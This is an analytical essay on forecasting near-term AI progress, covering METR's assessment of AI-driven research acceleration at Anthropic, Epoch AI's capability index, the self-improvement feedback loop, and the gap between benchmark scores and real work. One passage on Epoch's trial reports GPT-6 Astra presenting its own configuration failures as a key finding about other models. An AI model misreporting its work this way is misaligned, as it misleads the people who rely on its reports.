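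Anthropic's recent speed-up may not mean that the whole field has sped up again. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast, which put its models in the lead, while Anthropic's kept rising at their old rate. Anthropic's pace then roughly doubled in late 2025, and its models took the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original rate. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

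If that is right, the second speed-up was a delayed copy of the first and gives little reason to expect a third. But the news agency AP (2026) reported that METR estimates Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, and some of that increase could come from AI's help with the research.

### Uncertainty about what drives the trend

Extending a trend without knowing its causes works until one of the causes changes. It would help to know how much of each year's gain comes from more training compute and how much from better methods, but estimates vary enormously.

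The estimate in Epoch AI's December 2025 paper starts from the formula

C = k·ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the return on extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To find k, Epoch AI compared models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe, so that only compute varied. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and they gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, Epoch AI could work out b for every model, and among the leading models b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

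The estimate of six has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. Two of the Llama families imply yearly efficiency gains of fourfold and fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. Epoch AI is suspicious of the third but found no strong reason to leave it out.

On the paper's original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. If compute stayed constant, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year, somewhat more than half the total. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or from less than a fifth of the total to about nine tenths. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from better methods at perhaps 60% to 80%.

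These figures also give a rough idea of how slower growth in compute would affect progress. Compute has to grow about 4.5-fold a year to supply the other 0.25 units. If growth fell to 2.5-fold, the current rate for new computing capacity, total progress would fall to about 0.45 units, or from about 13 ECI points a year to 11. The size of the drop depends on k, but in this model progress would continue at a slower rate.

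All of this assumes that outsiders know how much compute the models used, and for Anthropic they apparently don't. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of text-prediction loss and new information on compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set capability records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain came from algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

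An error of this kind distorts estimates of algorithmic progress. If outsiders using the formula think a model used ten times as much compute as it did, they will wrongly attribute 0.39 units of its capability to compute rather than to better methods. That is more than a year's worth of improvement in methods. The new information therefore suggests that methods have recently improved faster than outsiders thought, at least at Anthropic.

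It doesn't explain Mythos Preview, though. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that a claim about "most" models doesn't rule out the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If a much bigger training run produced the jump, repeating it would need another such increase in compute, but if better methods did, there is less reason to expect a pause. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, but that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

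Loss is no better a guide to next year's scores. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss after pretraining, the text-prediction stage, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability have not sped up to match. A forecaster who relied on loss would have missed the Claude models' gains and expected too much from OpenAI's. Extending the trend in capability scores, without considering its causes, would have worked better in both cases.

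### Tasks with no trend to extend

One objection to extrapolation comes from inside Epoch AI. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article in the group's newsletter, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do a little. But there is no trend to extend for tasks it can't do at all, because a straight line through years of zero scores predicts zero forever.

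Erdil's best example is a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. It left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025. A forecaster who had extended every trend in the table would have predicted only better versions of the systems of 2016. Erdil argues that economists made a similar mistake when they described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, and that Daron Acemoglu repeated it in 2024 when he estimated AI's ten-year effect on the economy mainly from the tasks that language models could already help with.

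Erdil starts instead from what the human brain needs to learn a task. By 2025 developers could match its estimated computing power and, for most tasks, its supply of data, but they still lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most about 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that finding another could take anywhere from the roughly 10^30 operations already used on AI to 10^45, with each tenfold step equally likely. If the total used on AI grew a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover 3 of the 15 steps, giving a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the chance should be considerably higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

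The result depends heavily on treating each step as equally likely, and Erdil gives little reason for this beyond caution. The method is also nearly useless for a single year. At the same rate of spending, one year covers about 0.6 of a step, which gives a 4% chance of reaching human-level AI, and the calculation doesn't estimate how much better the next models will be if that doesn't happen. Erdil's objection is to forecasts "beyond a horizon of a few years", and the history supports it over such periods.

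For one-year forecasts, the objection applies mainly to particular abilities. An overall index can keep rising steadily while the tasks behind the rise change completely, because benchmark makers add harder tests as models master the old ones. But the index can't estimate a new test's difficulty accurately while every model is failing it. Epoch AI's December 2025 paper acknowledges that the method probably overestimates a test's difficulty when nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect models to start passing the newest tests later than they will.

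## The case that AI research will speed itself up

Extending a straight line through past scores works as a forecast while the effort behind each year's progress keeps growing at its usual pace. That pace may be changing, because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Better models speed up AI research, which then produces better models sooner. Forecasters who think this feedback loop is strong expect next year's progress to exceed any trend line through past scores. The loop's strength depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, and a modest disagreement about them can grow into a tenfold disagreement about progress within a year.

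### A simple model of the loop

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought splits the loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour. That labour adds to total research effort, which also includes the computing power used for experiments. More effort then produces a more capable model.

Growth economists have a standard formula for research that fits this well. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to

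E^λ · A^(−β)

where E is research effort, λ is the return to that effort, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only about 40%. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace that a given effort can sustain, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

While people do the research, E depends mostly on hiring and budgets. Once AI does nearly all of it, E rises with A, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. Putting A in place of E gives

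growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ−β is positive, each doubling of A takes less time than the previous one, even if the company buys no more chips. If λ−β is negative, progress slows unless computing power grows, even though AI is doing all the work.

Here is an invented example in which the first doubling takes three months:

| λ−β | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Growth in a year |
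|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0, 2.4, 2.0, 1.6 | about 100-fold |
| 0 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 16-fold |
| −0.3 | 3.0, 3.7, 4.5, 5.6 | about 9-fold |

Two forecasters could agree about today's pace, disagree modestly about λ−β, and end up more than tenfold apart after a year. Early data wouldn't help them much to settle the disagreement, because after six months A has grown 4.8-fold in the top row and 3.5-fold in the bottom row, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. The starting pace also has a large effect. If the first doubling took four months, A would grow 16-fold in a year in the top row instead of 100-fold.

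In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite after 16 months, so something the formula leaves out must slow the growth before then. One omitted factor is the time it takes to train an AI model. When the AI Futures Project added that delay to its own, much more detailed model in August 2026, very fast accelerations became less likely.

A is also not a test score. Epoch AI's estimate of the return to compute implies that the gap between the top and bottom rows would be worth about ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), less than a year of progress at the recent average pace.

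### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the loop's strength is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. The team reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

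METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.

The main published measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR's chart shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29, as 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions, for example about how hard each test is, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Multiplying the old pace of 15 points by those ratios gives 17 to 44 points a year. If four points still corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, the 27-point gap between those two rates would mean about a hundredfold difference in time horizon after one year, although that conversion has recently worked badly for Anthropic's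 models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to the whole pace. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

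That result depends heavily on which models are included. When METR added other developers' models, the overall ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. With a ratio of 1.4 and the same 80% share, the AI-driven acceleration would be only 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Both choices of data are reasonable, and the broader one puts METR's finding at the top of Greenblatt's range instead of well above it.

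Part of the speed-up could also be a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models' scores alone could be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and these don't fit that explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards. This fit the data well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, so the pace would still have risen, but by less than METR's headline figure.

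### How the AI Futures Project responded

The AI Futures Project has built the feedback loop into a forecasting model and updates its forecasts every few months. Its 2026 updates show how much the results depend on a few inputs.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six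 months.

By August the group had come to prefer a method that avoids time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The number of months until the Automated Coder is then

d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

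where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.2 doublings or 21 months, giving May 2028.

The weak point is today's uplift, for which Kokotajlo considered evidence ranging from 1.04 to 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030 and 4 gives September 2027. The three authors also gave different medians for the Automated Coder after taking everything into account. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

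METR's assessment came out less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that it implied an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a figure that high in November 2026 at less than 4%. The 1.7 figure was also about five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*.

They now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

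Several methods support the new forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the link between ECI points and research speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
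| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence. Most use Anthropic's own figures or METR's account of Anthropic. The full model's forecast also comes from extreme runs. The forecasters ran the model with many combinations of settings and kept the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, although the model gave that speed-up a very low probability. Such runs tend to stay extreme. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast became slower. They say they have not worked out why the model was wrong.

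METR's *Notes* include a very different forecast from February 2026, which METR researcher Thomas Kwa made with a simpler, eight-parameter model based on the AI Futures Project's. It put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa made the forecast before the evidence from Anthropic came out, so it isn't a reply to the November update, but it shows that models of the same kind can give dates years apart.

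METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study that asked experts to forecast the effects of such a speed-up, which seemed even further off at the time. METR wrote that, on recent trends, AI agents might match human researchers on difficult months-long projects "in under a decade". It also noted that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months once AI automates the research.

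### Does AI speed up researchers enough?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that a company would need to make its researchers closer to ten times as productive, rather than twice, to double its overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the confidential version.

AI progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's result.

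Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments are equally important, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Lastly, a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary boost would be a factor of around 10, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff have informally reported an actual speed-up of about a factor of 12.

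If researchers work ten times as fast, METR's estimate makes sense. If not, either AI caused less of the acceleration or one of Cotra's assumptions is wrong. The evidence on researchers' productivity varies widely.

In METR's first controlled trial, from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and found them 4% to 20% faster with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which reports the second trial, calls its result unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people whom AI helps most. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

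Another approach is to measure output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have sped up individuals by a factor of more than 2, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's modelling.

| Evidence | Speed of work compared with no AI |
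|---|---|
| First METR trial, early 2025 | 20% slower |
| Second METR trial, from August 2025 | 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast |
| Inference from Anthropic's merged code, second quarter of 2026 | More than 2 times as fast |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 times as fast |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | About 12 times as fast |

Some of this spread reflects real improvement in the tools, and some reflects different kinds of work. But the highest figures come from asking people how much faster they feel they work. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's past research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

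Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably exaggerate, but reply that a steady exaggeration wouldn't explain why the answers grew from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That is a fair defence of the trend, unless staff have become more enthusiastic as the models have improved. It doesn't help establish the level, which Cotra's comparison needs.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did not rely on self-reports or on people willing to work without AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

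This speed-up is relative to using Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. For Fable 5 to reach Cotra's figure of 10, Opus 4.6 would need to have made them more than five times as fast. Anthropic's staff had stronger internal models, so their speed-up may have been larger than the participants'. But the pilot covered only one task, with an obvious measure of success, and AI does best at that kind of work.

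### Limits on computing power and ideas

The usual objection to the feedback loop is that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. If a researcher has ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips to test them on, most of the ideas will have to wait.

In the simple model, a shortage of computing power lowers λ. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.7, so λ−β is 0.3, as in the top row of the earlier table. If labour is only half of research effort and the supply of chips is fixed, λ falls to 0.5 and λ−β to −0.2. With the same three-month first doubling, a year's growth drops from about 100-fold to about 10-fold.

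Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme version of the objection, which holds that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled without faster compute growth. But Davidson finds a milder version more plausible, in which computing power caps progress at several times today's pace. The doubling is consistent with both a cap at that level and no cap, so it doesn't help to decide between them. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs than anyone has yet done, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not discover those methods however fast they worked.

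Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a second loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd points out that this need not mean any company's revenue growth was speeding up. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

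The other limit is that ideas get harder to find. Evidence from Anthropic mildly supports the case for acceleration despite this limit. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks from the public version.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Davidson argues that if research effort wasn't growing faster then, each unit of effort must have been producing more progress, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. Doubting AI's contribution therefore doesn't fully answer the case for acceleration, unless hiring or the growth of computing power for experiments had also sped up.

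Davidson now considers the loop more likely to be self-accelerating, but thinks it "could still go either way" and is less confident than the AI Futures Project. A loop that weakens as it runs could still bring a burst of fast progress. In the invented example, A grows about 9-fold in a year when λ−β is −0.3.

### Gains on tests that are easy to grade

The AECI, like the measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration, consists mostly of tests that a computer can grade, so it may overstate progress on other tasks.

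The feedback loop depends on whether AI is improving at the parts of research that still need people. According to Newsroom America, METR's November tests of public models included two tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which is difficult to apply when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction.

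This counts against forecasts that depend on AI having research taste. In the median run of the AI Futures Project's filtered model, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Designing an evaluation that an expert would want to use is a fair test of that skill, and the public models failed it. Anthropic's internal models may be better, and a company can get a large speed-up from AI that only writes code and runs experiments. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to do the rest of a researcher's work, including the parts that require taste.

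Anthropic may also simply have been late to the gains that OpenAI got from reinforcement learning in 2024, as nostalgebraist suggested. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the coding agents of the time weren't good enough. This explanation is compatible with METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, but not with its view that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now. According to Cotra, the material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for the second view.

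### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which findings depended on the removed material. According to Mowshowitz, the information METR could see included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, scores of internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results.

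Outside forecasters therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. Those who trust it fully will start from an AI-driven acceleration factor of about 1.7, while those who use only the published data can defend a figure not much above 1. In the feedback model, this initial difference grows over the year.

Anthropic's public and private accounts already differed before METR's visit. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could reasonably have taken that to mean a factor of about 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR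 calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The factor of 2 matters in practice because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on private data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

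Researchers at AI companies had been telling outsiders for some time that automation was close. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that some company researchers they respected expected it sooner than the group did, and were becoming more insistent about it. The group gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later. That was reasonable, since people inside a company may be overexcited or have something to sell. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most information about AI and its risks comes from the companies, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was there. But in this case, discounting the insiders' views made the forecasts worse.

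Full access to the confidential evidence would narrow the disagreement but not end it. METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

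## The case that test scores run ahead of practical ability

Most people who expect a smaller gain next year accept the test scores. They argue that AI companies have become very good at producing abilities that a computer can grade, and that forecasters mistake those grades for a measure of how well AI does work in general. By November 2026, the longest time horizons on METR's tasks had reached about a working week, but OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks inside the company, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

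### Why checkable tasks improve first

Reinforcement learning requires every attempt to be evaluated. A computer can test a program or compare a mathematical answer with the known one in seconds, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts. Evaluating a research direction may take a year, and experts may still disagree about whether it was a good one.

Reinforcement learning is slow even when every answer is graded correctly. In October 2025 Understanding AI reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "terrible" but thought everything before it was much worse. The training algorithm scores thousands of tokens of reasoning by whether the final answer was right, which Karpathy likened to "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who gets a problem wrong can often find the mistaken step and learn from it. A model needs many more attempts, which is practical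 only if each one is easy to check.

Unreliable grading also increases the number of attempts needed for training. If a grader marks each attempt as good or bad and is right with probability p, random errors shrink the average difference in marks between good and bad attempts by a factor of 2p − 1. The training algorithm then needs roughly 1/(2p − 1)² times as many attempts as with a perfect grader to distinguish that difference from noise.

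| How often the grader is right | Attempts needed, compared with a perfect grader |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.04 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 60% | 25 times |

By this arithmetic, harder-to-check tasks take more training to learn, but they can still be learned. Slow feedback is a separate problem. If each verdict takes three months, a company gets only four rounds of learning a year. Consistent grading errors are worse, because if graders reliably prefer research plans that sound impressive, extra attempts will teach the model to sound impressive.

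Benchmark makers need cheap and reliable grading, so the tasks in most benchmarks, including METR's, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Understanding AI points out. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar complaint and notes that METR itself listed five systematic differences between its original tasks and real ones, starting with automatic scoring. METR was open about this, and the first sentence of Bloom and colleagues' abstract says that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". The complaint is about forecasters who extend METR's trend line and leave out the caveat.

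### METR's tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues wrote the November update partly to fill this gap. Models fell short on both of its judgement tasks, which were designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, but he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

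The same results also show some progress. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's staff still found none of these designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than what they would want to use in their own research.

Two verbal grades a year apart are a weak basis for a forecast. Faisal notes that METR had few judgement tasks and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sceptics can therefore show that models are behind on judgement, but can't tell from METR's tests how quickly they are catching up.

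### Trials on real work

*The Epoch Brief* describes an October 2026 trial in which Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

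*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

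GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading only the write-up could easily have believed this, so catching the mistake would have required checking the whole experiment.

Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

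| Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent, so the true pattern is probably less extreme. But scores could rise for a long time while AI takes over almost no work, and then AI could take over most of it quickly. This supports the sceptics' account of the recent past, but it should make them less confident in their forecasts for the near future.

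Epoch removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered lowers the average score, so the average understates progress unless it includes the removed tasks. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November trial.

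AI companies' internal data cover far more work than Epoch's 11 tasks. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that OpenAI had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at where agents remain uneven. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. These findings are compatible because a system can complete some tasks that would take a person days and still fail at many that would take hours.

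The coding failures more likely happen because the work isn't self-contained than because it is hard to check, since code is among the easiest kinds of work to check. An engineer changing a company's inference software has to know how the rest of the system behaves, while a benchmark problem usually includes everything needed to solve it.

### How large is the gap?

Naam converted the companies' figures to 80% time horizons. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the same models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

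Naam also gives much bigger ratios. The best model on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Matching the models cuts these ratios by about three quarters, to 33 and 41, which are fairer for judging whether benchmarks exaggerate what a given model can do.

The gap also looks smaller at a lower success rate. If OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of tasks lasting around three hours and 80% of tasks lasting 16 minutes, a curve of METR's shape gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The benchmark estimate for the same models is about nine hours at 80%, or 44 hours at 50% if the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, as METR usually finds, so the gap at 50% is about twentyfold. This calculation is rough, and the two OpenAI figures may not cover the same tasks, but it suggests that unreliability on short tasks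 is an important part of the problem.

A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so it does not by itself refute the benchmarks. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they lag by about 18 months. In the long run, whether the gap is growing therefore matters more than its size.

Naam thinks the gap between test scores and practical ability is growing fast, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. If that continues, it will be a serious problem for anyone forecasting practical ability from test scores. But four months is a short period, and staff choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI found that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If staff respond to better agents by giving them harder work, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than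 the agents' ability. Naam also acknowledges objections that some assigned tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has published much less of this kind of data, may be far ahead.

### AI as a normal technology

Even AI that could do the work might take a long time to change the economy. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate improvements in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve very quickly, but adoption depends on how fast firms, professions and laws change, so they expect the main economic effects to take decades. They also object to using exams to measure whether AI can do a job, because a model can pass the bar exam but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

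The standard historical example is the electric motor, which Understanding AI takes from a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Companies began to sell electric motors in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s. Older factories drove every machine from one shaft connected to a steam engine. The big gains came from putting a motor at each workstation, which meant owners had to redesign the building. David thought computers were going through a similar delay. US productivity did rise faster from 1997 to 2004, although it's hard to know how much computers contributed.

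A popular piece of evidence for slow adoption is much weaker. Critics such as Gary Marcus have cited a July 2025 MIT study as showing that 95% of company AI projects fail, but that figure applied to custom-built business tools. Companies successfully implemented 40% of projects based on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

AI may also spread faster than motors did, since a company can start using a new model without rebuilding anything. The comparison is most convincing for work that involves many handovers between people or legal responsibility, and least convincing for AI research, where the companies building the models are also their keenest users. AI could therefore take decades to spread through most of the economy and still speed up its own development next year.

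### Same scores, different decades

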